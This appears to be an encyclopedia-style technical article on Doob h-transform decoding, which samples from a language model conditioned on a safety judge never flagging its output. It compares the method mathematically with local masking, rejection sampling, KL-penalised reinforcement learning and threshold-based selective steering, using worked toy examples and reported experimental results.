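# Doob h-transform decoding: sampling from a language model conditioned on never producing harmful output

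## Text generation as a process that harm can kill

Doob h-transform decoding is a way of sampling text from a language model on the condition that the text never becomes harmful. A model run many times on the same prompt may give harmful answers on some runs and harmless ones on others. The method aims to produce only the harmless answers, in the same relative proportions as the model would. It treats generation as a random process that harm can stop ("kill", in the vocabulary of probability theory) and tilts each step towards continuations that are more likely to stay harmless. Doob (1957), in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, developed the mathematics for randomly moving particles. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, proved that it works for language models whose output has to obey a formal grammar, such as that of a programming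 language. Applying it to harm is best read as a proposal that combines known techniques. Harm is a less clear-cut constraint than grammar, and the proposal needs some definitions first.

### Tokens, prefixes and the Markov property

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text ends when the program draws a special end token.

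The prefix s is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and p(v|s) is the probability that token v comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.2 given the first, the pair has probability 0.1. Drawing one token at a time, without planning ahead, therefore produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Chat systems usually discard the least likely tokens before drawing, so their output no longer follows these probabilities exactly. The "base model" is the model with its probabilities p unchanged.

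A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the present state. For text, the last token alone is too small a state, because the word after "bank" depends on whether the paragraph was about rivers or loans. The standard solution is to enlarge the state. Aboulalaâ uses the window of recent tokens that the model can read, and shows that this window moves as a Markov chain. For harm, the whole prefix is the safer choice, because text that has left the window may still affect whether the output is judged harmful. With the whole prefix as the state, the Markov property holds almost by definition. The chain moves from s to sv, the prefix s with token v appended, with probability p(v|s). Each step makes the prefix longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state, and the possible texts form a tree with the prompt at its root.

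### The judge and the killing time

Something has to decide which texts count as harmful. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, call it a safety oracle, a function that takes any token sequence up to a maximum length and returns 0 for harmless or 1 for harmful. They assume nothing about how it works, so it could be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. This report calls it the judge. A text counts as "safe" if the judge returns 0, even when the judge is wrong.

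The killing time is the first step at which the judge labels the prefix harmful. Generation stops there and the text counts as lost. If that never happens, the text survives. *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations* (Del Moral and Gerber, 2026) describes a more general version studied in probability theory, in which a chain in state x at time t dies with probability 1 − G(x), where G is a function with values from 0 to 1 that may change with t. A judge that answers only yes or no is the special case in which G is always 0 or 1.

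Existing guard models already use a rule close to this one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one judge that assesses finished responses and another that labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial during generation. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluates judges of the second kind, called streaming safeguards, by counting a response as unsafe if the safeguard triggers at any point, which is the same as the killing rule.

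It is less obvious where in a text the harm begins. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a security team at the Chinese company Ant Group, found considerable noise in an existing dataset that labels individual tokens as harmful, because harm often lies in how words combine. The team therefore had a language model label prefixes of each response, adding one sentence at a time and stopping at the first unsafe prefix. They recorded the start of the last added sentence as the onset of harm, which gives a killing time measured in sentences. The team also noticed that most unsafe responses in existing safety datasets turn harmful near the beginning, so a judge can score well on them without having to handle long harmless openings.

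### Harm that lasts and verdicts that wait

Nazeri and colleagues require harm to be permanent, meaning that if a text is harmful, so is every longer text that begins with it. They borrow the condition from the verification of physical systems, where a robot that has hit an obstacle has failed no matter what it does next. Working instructions for a weapon fit this condition well, since a disclaimer at the end does not make them harmless. Under this condition, the verdict is the same whether the judge checks the text at every step or only at the end, but checking at every step saves the computation needed to finish a text that is already harmful.

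Other cases do not fit. An answer might open with "Some people drink bleach to cure infections" and go on to say that this does not work and can be fatal. A judge that sees only the first sentence might well flag the answer, but it should pass the answer after seeing all of it, so in this case it is more sensible to judge the finished text.

This second case needs no new theory. Every unfinished prefix counts as alive, the judge runs once, at the last step, and a rejection kills the text there, so the killing time is either the final step or never. Alpay and Senturk work in this setting because an unfinished program is usually not valid, and only the completed one can be checked. They count a text as accepted only if it ends with the end-of-text token. For harm, it seems more natural to judge an answer that reaches the length limit as it stands, since being cut short does not make it dangerous.

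The two rules can still disagree about the same text with the same judge. The bleach answer is killed if the first flag is enough, but survives if the verdict comes only at the end. Killing at the first flag also makes harm permanent by construction, regardless of later verdicts. Which rule is right depends partly on the product. If users see each token as it appears, they will have read the alarming sentence before the correction arrives, whereas a system that holds back the whole answer can wait for the final verdict.

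### The survival function and the hazard

For a given killing rule, the survival function h(s) is the probability that the base model, sampling normally from prefix s, finishes without being killed. Alpay and Senturk also use "survival function" for the probability that a partial text ends up grammatical.

At the ends of the tree the value is known: h is 1 for a finished text that is safe and 0 for any text that the judge has killed. Everywhere else it follows from one step of reasoning. From s the model moves to sv with probability p(v|s), and from there it survives with probability h(sv). Adding up over all tokens gives

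h(s) = Σᵥ p(v|s) h(sv).

The survival chance of a prefix is the average of the survival chances one token later, weighted by how likely each token is. In principle, one can therefore compute these chances by starting from the finished texts and working backwards to the prompt.

As a toy example, suppose a prompt asks how people pick locks, and the model has three possible first tokens. "Historically" has probability 0.5, "First" has probability 0.4, and a slur, which the judge kills immediately, has probability 0.1. After either of the other two tokens, the answer ends with one more token, safely 90 per cent of the time after "Historically" but only 25 per cent of the time after "First". The probability of survival from the prompt is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.55.

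The hazard at a prefix is the chance of being killed at the very next step. It is a different quantity from survival, and the toy case pulls the two apart:

| Prefix | Hazard | Survival h |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt + "Historically" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Prompt + "First" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The first two rows have the same hazard but very different chances of survival. At the prompt, most of the danger lies two steps ahead, after the harmless-looking word "First", and the hazard covers only the next step. The survival probability h(s) equals (1 − hazard) times the average survival probability over the next tokens that are not killed at once. At the prompt this is 0.9 × 0.61, or 0.55 again. The gap between the hazard and the total risk is widest when the judge evaluates only the finished text, because the hazard is then zero until the text is about to finish, however low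 its chance of survival.

Small hazards also add up. If each token carried a constant one-in-a-thousand risk of harm, a 500-token answer would survive only about 61 per cent of the time. Any survival probability therefore has to come with a horizon, the maximum number of tokens over which the text has to stay safe.

Safety researchers often report the complement of h. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the "harmful reachability" of a prompt as the probability that the model, sampled within a horizon of L tokens, produces a continuation the judge calls harmful. With the same judge and horizon, this equals 1 − h at the prompt. The paper measures it because a model can refuse in the one run a tester sees and still assign noticeable probability to harmful answers.

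Any sampler that avoids harm has to change the base model's probabilities somewhere. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

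### Doob's paths and the walk that stays positive

Doob's paper was about Brownian motion, the erratic path of a particle knocked about at random, rather than about avoiding danger. It studied how certain functions behave as such a path nears the edge of a region. These functions are harmonic, meaning that the value at each point equals the average over any small sphere centred there. Doob took a positive function h that was harmonic, or from a slightly wider class, and multiplied the probability density of moving from one point to another by the value of h at the destination divided by its value at the start. The resulting paths drift towards places where h is large. He called them h-paths, and said he would call them "conditional Brownian paths" once his results justified the name. The results did justify it, because for suitable choices of h, the h-paths are Brownian paths conditioned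 to converge to one particular point.

The survival function is harmonic in the same sense because of the backward recursion, which averages over next tokens instead of over a sphere. Doob's ratio therefore carries over to text, where it is the survival probability after a token divided by the survival probability before it.

The standard example of the construction is a simple random walk. A walker stands at a whole number x and moves up or down by one on the toss of a fair coin. Reaching zero kills the walk. Denisov and Wachtel (2026), in *Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks*, show that the right h here is x, because it vanishes at zero and equals the average of x − 1 and x + 1. Doob's ratio changes the chance of an upward step from 1/2 to (x + 1)/(2x), and that of a downward step to (x − 1)/(2x). The correction shrinks as the walker gets farther from zero. At height 1 the walker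 must go up, while the chance of going up is 75 per cent at height 2, 55 per cent at height 10 and 50.5 per cent at height 100.

Probabilists call the result a random walk conditioned to stay positive, and Denisov and Wachtel check that the name is accurate. For large n, the fair walk survives n steps from height x with probability close to x√(2/(πn)). Over 10,000 steps, the probability is roughly 0.8 per cent from height 1 and 8 per cent from height 10. When the fair walk is conditioned on surviving n steps, its step probabilities converge to exactly the values above as n grows.

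A fair walk, however, is certain to hit zero eventually, so its chance of surviving forever is zero from every height, and h = x can only express relative chances. *Random walks in time-inhomogeneous random environment conditioned to stay positive* (2022) therefore distinguishes staying positive up to time n from never reaching zero. A walk with an upward bias has a positive chance of surviving forever. *Doob’s h-Transform and Conditional Markov Chains* (2026), an introductory essay, gives this chance as 1 − (q/p)ˣ for a walk that starts at height x and steps up with probability p and down with a smaller probability q. With p = 0.6, that is one third from height 1 and five ninths from height 2.

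Text generation with a fixed horizon belongs under the first meaning. Survival is then an ordinary probability that depends on the present state and the number of steps left. For the walk, the essay gives h a second argument that counts those steps. For text, h doesn't need this argument because the prefix's length already determines how many tokens remain before the horizon.

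## The exact safe sampler and the case for it

Doob's ratio turns the survival function into a sampler. After prefix s, the safe sampler picks token v with probability

q(v|s) = p(v|s) h(sv) / h(s).

The method relies on the theorem that, for every prefix s with h(s) above zero, q(v|s) equals the probability that the base model picks v after s, given that the text stays safe. If h(s) is zero, the base model has no safe continuation of s and the formula is undefined.

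### The proof

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. The probability that v comes next, given survival, is the probability that v comes next (p(v|s)), times the probability of survival after v (h(sv)), divided by the probability of survival before v (h(s)). Alpay and Senturk give this proof for grammars, but it doesn't depend on what the constraint is.

The new probabilities also have to sum to one. They do, because the backward recursion makes the sum of p(v|s)h(sv) over all tokens v equal to h(s), and each term is divided by h(s). *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges* (2021) treats this recursion as the only condition a positive function h has to meet, so many functions would produce a valid random process. The survival function is the one that equals 1 at safe endings and 0 at harmful ones, and these end values make the resulting process avoid harm.

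For whole texts the formula becomes simpler. Let x be the prompt and y = v₁v₂…vₙ a finished text. Multiplying the safe sampler's probabilities along y gives

q(y) = p(y) × h(xv₁)/h(x) × h(xv₁v₂)/h(xv₁) × … × h(xy)/h(xv₁…vₙ₋₁).

When the sampler's token probabilities are multiplied together, each intermediate survival probability appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. That leaves p(y)h(xy)/h(x), where x is the prompt. This equals p(y)/h(x) for a safe text and zero for a harmful one. Every safe text therefore becomes more likely by the same factor. If the base model gives one safe answer three times as often as another, so does the safe sampler.

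The theorem also holds for models that don't generate text from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues, 2026) proves it for masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in no fixed order. The paper also shows that an existing decoder for these models produces biased outputs, even though it samples exactly from the valid completions at every step. The decoder calculates the chance of a valid ending as if the model's current predictions for the blanks were final, but the model revises them after each step. In left-to-right generation, taking h from one sampler and using it with another is a similar mistake. For example, a chat system that discards unlikely tokens before sampling has a different survival function from the unmodified base model.

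A program would add ln h(sv) to the score that the model assigns to token v before normalising the scores into probabilities. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it does not matter if the estimates of h are all too high by the same factor. This is also why relative chances were enough for the random walk. The sampler still needs a separate value of h for every candidate token, and computing these values exactly is usually infeasible.

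### A two-token example

Suppose a prompt has two possible first tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the text ends after one more token. The finished text is safe with probability 0.1 after A and 0.95 after B. The judge rejects unsafe texts.

The survival probability at the prompt is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44, so the base model produces harm 56 per cent of the time. The safe sampler picks A with probability 0.6 × 0.1/0.44 = 0.136 and B with probability 0.4 × 0.95/0.44 = 0.864. At the second token it always picks the safe ending; after A, for instance, that ending has probability 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1.

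Local masking, by contrast, leaves the first token's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4, because neither A nor B is harmful by itself. It removes the harmful ending only at the second token. The table compares the probabilities of the four possible texts.

| Text | Base model | Local masking | Safe sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe ending | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.136 |
| A, harmful ending | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
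| B, safe ending | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.864 |
| B, harmful ending | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods remove all harmful output, but they produce the remaining safe texts in different proportions. The base model writes the safe B text about six times as often as the safe A text, and the safe sampler keeps that ratio. Under local masking, the safe A text becomes the more common of the two, because the model still starts with A as often as before and the mask then forces an ending that the base model would rarely have written.

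The safe sampler makes the harmless text that begins with A more likely, raising its probability from 0.06 to 0.136, even though the probability of the token A falls from 0.6 to 0.136. The token becomes less likely only because the harmful text that begins with A loses probability.

### From grammar to harm

According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Park and colleagues defined the survival function for language models in 2024 under the name "expected future grammaticality", meaning the probability that a continuation of the prefix ends up grammatical, and used it to correct next-token probabilities. Alpay and Senturk's March 2026 paper identified this correction as Doob's transform. Nie and colleagues, who call the same quantity "future validity", present Alpay and Senturk's work as concurrent with their own and do not claim the connection to Doob for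 themselves.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) consider a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but should otherwise behave normally. They multiply the model's probability for each whole text by 1 if the text is clean and by 0 if it contains a curse, then renormalise. (The paper's printed definition swaps the two values.) The result is the safe sampler's distribution over finished texts, with a curse detector as the judge. The paper doesn't break this distribution down into next-token probabilities, so no survival function appears.

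Other safety papers use the remaining pieces for different purposes. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* measures the probability of harm but doesn't use it to choose tokens. *ProbGuard* (2026) samples many continuations of an unfinished response to estimate the probability that it will end up unsafe, and stops the response early if the risk looks high. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats refusal, rather than harm, as the absorbing state, which the Markov chain never leaves once it has entered, and studies how training can make refusals persist. No paper seems to combine these pieces into a sampler for harmless text and call it a Doob transform. The theorem still covers that case, but the experiments on grammar don't show how well the sampler would work for harm.

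### The smallest change that removes all harm

The main argument for the safe sampler is that it removes harmful texts without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. A base model's fluency, knowledge and variety depend on those probabilities, so a safety method that changes them may lose some of these qualities. Among all distributions that give harmful text zero probability, the safe sampler's has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's.

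The proof takes two steps. Let r be any distribution over safe texts only. For a safe text, p(y) = h(prompt) q(y), by the cancellation above. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) ln[r(y) / (h(prompt) q(y))] = KL(r‖q) − ln h(prompt).

The term −ln h(prompt) does not depend on r. The term KL(r‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals q. The minimum is therefore −ln h(prompt), and only the safe sampler attains it.

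*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for a safety filter, as part of a method that fine-tunes reasoning models on their own answers after a guard model approves them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the same minimality for any yes-or-no check and traces it to a 1975 result in information geometry.

In the two-token example, the exact safe sampler's KL divergence from the base model is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats. For local masking, it is 0.6 × ln(0.60/0.06) + 0.4 × ln(0.40/0.38), or 1.40 nats. The difference of 0.58 nats is KL(r‖q), the divergence of the masked distribution r from the safe sampler's distribution q. Even a sampler that always printed the safe B text would be closer to the base model than local masking, with a divergence of −ln 0.38, or 0.97 nats.

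Splitting the KL divergence from the base model by token explains why. The safe sampler diverges by 0.46 nats on the first token, where it shifts probability from A to B, and by 0.36 on the second. Local masking leaves the first token unchanged and diverges by 1.40 nats on the second, mostly because it so often picks A and then has to force an ending that the base model gives only a one-in-ten chance. The early shift toward B lowers the total because the safe sampler has to force that ending less often.

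The KL divergence from the base model also depends heavily on the prompt. If 999 in 1,000 of the base model's answers are safe, it is about 0.001 nats. If one in 100 is safe, it is 4.6 nats, and if one in a million is, 13.8. These figures are the minimum for every method that removes all harm, including methods that retrain the model, because the proof doesn't depend on how r is produced. Always giving a fixed refusal usually produces a divergence well above the minimum. If the base model would give that exact refusal once in 1,000 runs, the divergence is 6.9 nats, even on a prompt where half of the model's answers are safe and the minimum is 0.69.

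Lee and colleagues also derive a guarantee that matters mostly for harmless prompts. The total variation distance between the safe sampler and the base model, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, is exactly 1 − h(prompt). The average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, therefore differs between the two by at most 1 − h(prompt). On a mathematics question with a survival probability h(prompt) of 0.999, the safe sampler's accuracy is at most 0.1 percentage points lower than the base model's.

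The claim that the safe sampler is the closest harm-free distribution to the base model depends on measuring closeness by KL divergence. Any harm-free distribution has a total variation distance of at least 1 − h(prompt) from the base model, because it has to remove that much probability from harmful texts. It reaches this minimum whenever it gives every safe text at least its original probability. Local masking does so in the example (0.60 against 0.06, and 0.40 against 0.38), so it ties with the safe sampler at 0.56. Total variation measures how much probability moves but not where it goes, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. The reason to prefer KL divergence is that it also penalises making a rare text common, as local masking does with the safe A text. Reversing the arguments of the divergence would not help, because KL(p‖r) is infinite for every r that excludes a text the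 base model can write.

Closeness to the base model may not be desirable. If most of the base model's safe answers to a prompt are evasive, the same proportion of the safe sampler's answers will be evasive. The minimality result guarantees closeness to the base model, but it can't make the answers better than the model's own safe ones, and it depends on the judge to classify answers as safe correctly.

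### How much local masking distorts

Local masking is the obvious alternative to the exact sampler because it takes little compute and tools for structured output already use it. Nie and colleagues observe that masking amounts to setting the theorem's h to 1 for every token it allows. They prove, as do Alpay and Senturk, that masking matches the exact sampler at a given prefix only if all allowed tokens have the same survival probability.

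When the survival probabilities differ, the distortion depends on how far apart they are. Alpay and Senturk define the spread Γ as the largest survival probability among the allowed next tokens divided by the smallest. They then prove that, for a single step,

KL(masked‖exact) ≤ ln Γ, and total variation ≤ √(½ ln Γ).

The first bound holds because the divergence equals the log of the average survival probability minus the average log survival probability, both under the masked distribution. These two terms differ by at most the range of ln h, which is ln Γ. The second bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, a general relation between the two measures.

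For the first token of the example, Γ is 0.95/0.1 = 9.5. The bound on the divergence is 2.25 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.58. The bound is loose, because no choice of token probabilities gives a divergence above about 0.59 at this Γ. The total variation bound is 1.06, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1, and it becomes informative only when Γ is below about 7.4. The bounds are therefore most useful for showing that masking is harmless when survival probabilities barely vary between tokens. For example, if they are all within 2 per cent of one another, the divergence at that step is at most 0.02 nats.

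Nie and colleagues give an exact formula for the divergence in the other direction. KL(exact‖masked) is the average of ln(h(sv)/h̄) over tokens drawn from the exact sampler, where h̄ is the average survival probability under masking. In the example, it is 0.46 nats at the first token.

An example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows how badly masking can distort probabilities, even with very simple rules. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The valid strings are 00000 and all 16 strings that begin with 1, so each should have probability 1/17. Under masking, the first digit is 0 half of the time, and after that only zeros are allowed, so 00000 has probability 1/2 and each of the other valid strings has probability 1/32.

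Real models show large distortions too. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, on sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. The total variation distance between the masked and exact distributions ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In an extreme task with balanced brackets, where the base model produced valid output about once in ten million attempts, the distance was 0.996. Correcting with exact values of h removed the gap on the JSON sets to within numerical precision.

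Another of their tests shows the mechanism. A string of 30 binary digits may contain at most 15 ones, and the base process writes a one with probability 0.7. Masking keeps the probability at 0.7 until the string has 15 ones, then allows only zeros. The exact sampler starts with a probability of 0.482 and so spreads the ones more evenly. The total variation distance between the masked and exact distributions is 0.909, even though computing h for this rule takes only a few hundred stored values.

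Masking could work better or worse for harm than these figures suggest. On an ordinary question, nearly all next tokens have survival probabilities close to 1, so masking should change little. Survival probabilities probably vary most where an answer to a dangerous request turns towards refusing or complying, which is also where the choice matters most. These grammar tools avoid dead ends by blocking any token that no valid text can follow, but a mask that blocks only immediately harmful tokens can let the model reach a prefix where the judge would reject every continuation. If the judge runs only on the finished text, the mask can't act until the last token.

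### Filtering whole texts gives the same distribution

A much simpler way to get the safe sampler's output is to draw a complete text from the base model, run the judge on it, and start again from the prompt if the judge rejects it. Korbak and colleagues call this filtering, or rejection sampling, and describe it as the simplest way to sample from the distribution they want.

Rejection sampling gives the same distribution as the safe sampler. Let h be the survival probability at the prompt. The first attempt produces a particular safe text y with probability p(y). The second attempt happens only if the first fails, so it contributes (1 − h)p(y), the third contributes (1 − h)²p(y), and so on. These terms sum to p(y)/h, which is the safe sampler's probability for y. Thimmaiah and colleagues therefore use rejection sampling from the unconstrained model as the reference for the exact distribution.

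Each new attempt must start from the prompt. If a system tried to save work by keeping the text up to the harmful token and redrawing only that token until the judge accepted it, it would be doing local masking, with the same distortion. In the example, it would still begin with A 60 per cent of the time. Restarting from the prompt moves probability from A to B, because texts that begin with A are rejected more often.

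With exact values of h, the h-transform and a plain filter produce finished answers with the same distribution, so the h-transform's answers are no safer or better. It does need only one pass, though, whereas the filter needs 1/h(prompt) attempts on average. That average is 2.3 in the example and grows without limit as safe text becomes rare. The h-transform can also show the user each token as soon as it is drawn, while the filter must hold back the whole text until the judge accepts it.

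### The limit of a growing penalty on harm

The same distribution appears in reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to fine-tune chat models. The standard objective is the average reward of the model's texts minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where a larger β keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution that maximises this objective is proportional to p(y) exp(reward/β).

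Suppose the reward is 0 for a safe text and −λ for a harmful one, with β set to 1 because only the ratio λ/β matters. Before normalization, the best distribution multiplies the weight of each harmful text by e^(−λ) and leaves the weights of safe texts unchanged. In the example, the share of harmful texts falls from 56 per cent without a penalty to 32 per cent at λ = 1, 0.85 per cent at λ = 5 and 0.006 per cent at λ = 10. The two safe texts keep their original ratio of 0.06 to 0.38 at every value of λ. As λ goes to infinity, the best distribution approaches the safe sampler's.

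Dymetman proves the convergence for binary rewards in general, in the equivalent form where the reward is fixed and β shrinks to zero. He also shows that β can be replaced by a more intuitive quantity, the share of outputs that should pass the check. In the example, a harm rate of one in 1,000 requires a penalty of 7.15. The KL divergence from the original model is then about 0.813 nats, compared with 0.821 for no harm at all. Removing the last tenth of a percentage point of harm therefore adds only about 0.008 nats, at least in theory.

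β must approach zero without reaching it. Without the KL term, every harm-free distribution earns the same maximum reward, including one that repeats a single harmless sentence forever. Among these distributions, even a very small KL term favours the one closest to the base model. A trained network can only approach the limit, because it normally gives every token some probability and so never completely rules out harmful texts.

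Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference. The base model is the prior, the statement "this text is harmless" is the evidence, and the safe sampler's distribution is the posterior. β determines how much to trust the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same view, describing a strong KL penalty as a modest update and the opposite extreme as treating the observation as "absolute truth". The exact safe sampler is at that extreme, because it treats the judge's verdict as certain.

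Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to sample from it. Reinforcement learning, filtering and decoding methods then become different ways of approximating the same target. This also separates two causes of failure. A system may produce harmful text because its judge accepted that text, which makes the target wrong, or because its sampler missed a correct target. Better estimates of h can fix only the second problem.

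### Soft killing

So far the judge has returned only yes or no. But many classifiers return a probability, and developers may want to make a doubtful text less likely rather than forbid it. Del Moral and Gerber's more general process allows for this, because the probability G(s) of surviving the step to prefix s can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The construction barely changes. Let h(s) now be the probability of surviving all the remaining steps, given that the text is still alive at s, with h = 1 at the end of every text. Then

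h(s) = Σᵥ p(v|s) G(sv) h(sv), and q(v|s) = p(v|s) G(sv) h(sv) / h(s).

The products p(v|s)G(sv) no longer sum to one, because killing removes some probability at each step. *Positive temperature dynamics on Gelfand-Tsetlin patterns restricted by wall* (2018) sets out Doob's transform for this kind of process, whose transition probabilities may sum to less than one. Dividing by h(s) makes the transformed probabilities sum to one. For a whole text, the survival probabilities cancel as before, which leaves p(y) times the product of all its G values, divided by h(prompt).

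In the example, suppose that harmful endings survive with probability 0.2 instead of 0. Then h is 0.28 after A, 0.96 after B and 0.552 at the prompt. The sampler picks A with probability 0.30, and 20 per cent of its texts are harmful, down from 56 per cent. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.27 nats, about a third of the divergence when harm is removed completely.

This is the same distribution that a finite penalty produces in reinforcement learning. Setting G = e^(−cost) at each step makes the product of survival probabilities equal to e^(−total cost), so a survival probability of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 1.61. *LatticeBridge* (Alpay and Kilictas, 2026) uses a related scheme to make a model include required phrases in a text. It multiplies the text's weight at each step by exp(λ × progress), where progress measures how much closer the text has come to containing all the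 phrases. As λ goes to infinity, only texts that contain every phrase remain. These factors can exceed 1, so they are not survival probabilities, but the same calculation applies.

Soft killing loses the guarantee, since any text whose G values are all positive remains possible. It can also distort the choice among harmless texts, which the hard version never does. If the classifier gives even harmless tokens a survival probability slightly below 1, the small hazards add up and the sampler drifts towards short answers. Scoring each finished text once, instead of scoring every token, avoids this bias.

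## The case for intervening only when safety is at risk

The safe sampler changes token probabilities wherever survival chances differ, even if every option is almost certain to end well. If one continuation of a recipe survives with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.990, the sampler slightly raises the first's probability relative to the second's, although neither is ordinarily considered dangerous. A rival view is that survival probability should be a threshold rather than a weight. Tokens that meet the threshold should keep their base-model probabilities relative to one another, and the system should intervene only against tokens that fall below it.

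In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) argue for intervening only when safety is at risk. They object that most existing methods also change answers that would have been safe anyway. Each such change can damage something the safety score doesn't measure, such as helpfulness, coherence or style. They call such a change an unnecessary intervention and treat it like a false alarm in a statistical test, where the null hypothesis is that the base model's answer would have been safe.

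### Threshold decoding step by step

The method starts from a value function, which gives the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model writes the rest. This is the survival function h under another name, with a judge that runs once, on the finished text. A cutoff c between 0 and 1 then divides the possible next tokens into two groups:

q(v|s) = p(v|s) / Z(s) if h(sv) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

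where Z(s) is the total base-model probability of the tokens that pass. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among all next-token distributions that use only tokens with a value of at least c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The divergence at that step is −ln Z(s), which is zero if every token passes. Wherever the text is in no danger, then, threshold decoding is simply the base model.

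They also prove that from any prefix the filter can reach, the chance of a safe ending is at least c and no lower than it would be without the filter. This holds because h(s) is an average of the values h(sv), and if that average is at least c, removing the values below c cannot lower it. The filter also never runs out of allowed tokens after the first one, because at least one value must be as high as the average.

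If h is exact, the filter does much better than this guarantee. A finished text has a survival probability of 1 or 0, so any positive cutoff c blocks every harmful text by the last token, and the choice of c only determines how early the filter acts. In practice, harmful text gets through because h is a learned estimate, which can be above the cutoff even when the text is harmful.

Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so the program draws one token from the base model, estimates its value and keeps it if the estimate reaches c. If not, it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. This is rejection sampling for a single token, and an accepted token follows the distribution above exactly, apart from errors in h. If all 40 fail, the program uses the one with the highest estimate.

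In the two-token example, a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 removes A, which has a survival probability of only 0.1, so the output is always the safe B text. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.97 nats, compared with 0.82 for exact conditioning. The filter also discards the safe text that begins with A, which makes up 0.06 of the base model's runs. Since 0.44 of all runs are safe, the filter intervenes unnecessarily in 13.6 per cent of the safe runs.

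### How the cutoff limits false alarms

A counting argument bounds this share for any prompt. Consider the runs of the base model that at some point reach a prefix with a survival probability below c. Fewer than c of them end safely and more than 1 − c end in harm, so the safe runs among them number less than c/(1 − c) times the harmful ones. Harmful runs make up 1 − h(prompt) of all runs. Dividing by the share of safe runs gives

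share of safe runs changed ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − h(prompt))/h(prompt).

Einbinder and colleagues reach the same bound through Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a gambler's money in a fair game ever reaches a given level. In the two-token example, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a bound of 1.27, which is useless because it exceeds 1. A cutoff just above 0.1 gives 0.141, close to the true 0.136. When the bound is averaged over many prompts, its second factor becomes the overall ratio of harmful to safe answers. For a base model that answers safely 84 per cent of the time, a cutoff of 0.5 would therefore disturb at most 19 per cent of safe answers.

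This proof needs exact values of h. When h is estimated, Einbinder and colleagues choose the cutoff c with conformal risk control, which uses held-out data to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a target. They collect safe answers from the base model and record the lowest estimate of h that each answer reaches during generation. The filter would have disturbed an answer exactly when this lowest estimate is below c. They then pick the highest cutoff that keeps the share of disturbed answers within a target α, with a small correction for sample size. For example, with 860 safe answers and a target of 5 per cent, the filter may disturb at most 42.

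The resulting guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds however bad the estimates are, provided that new safe answers come from the same source as the held-out ones. Even random estimates would meet the 5 per cent target, because calibration would push the cutoff low enough, but the filter would then catch few harmful answers. The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so a filter could meet it while constantly disturbing safe answers about medication, as long as it never touched questions about algebra.

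### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B) and three public datasets of safety-related prompts. Their estimator is a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts, with 16 or 24 sampled answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B judged the answers for both the training labels and the final scores, so the results measure how well the filter avoids answers that this judge labels harmful. The researchers agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 answers.

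The following figures are for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, on which the base model's answers were harmless 84 per cent of the time. Standard errors are at most 2.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to base answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
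| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

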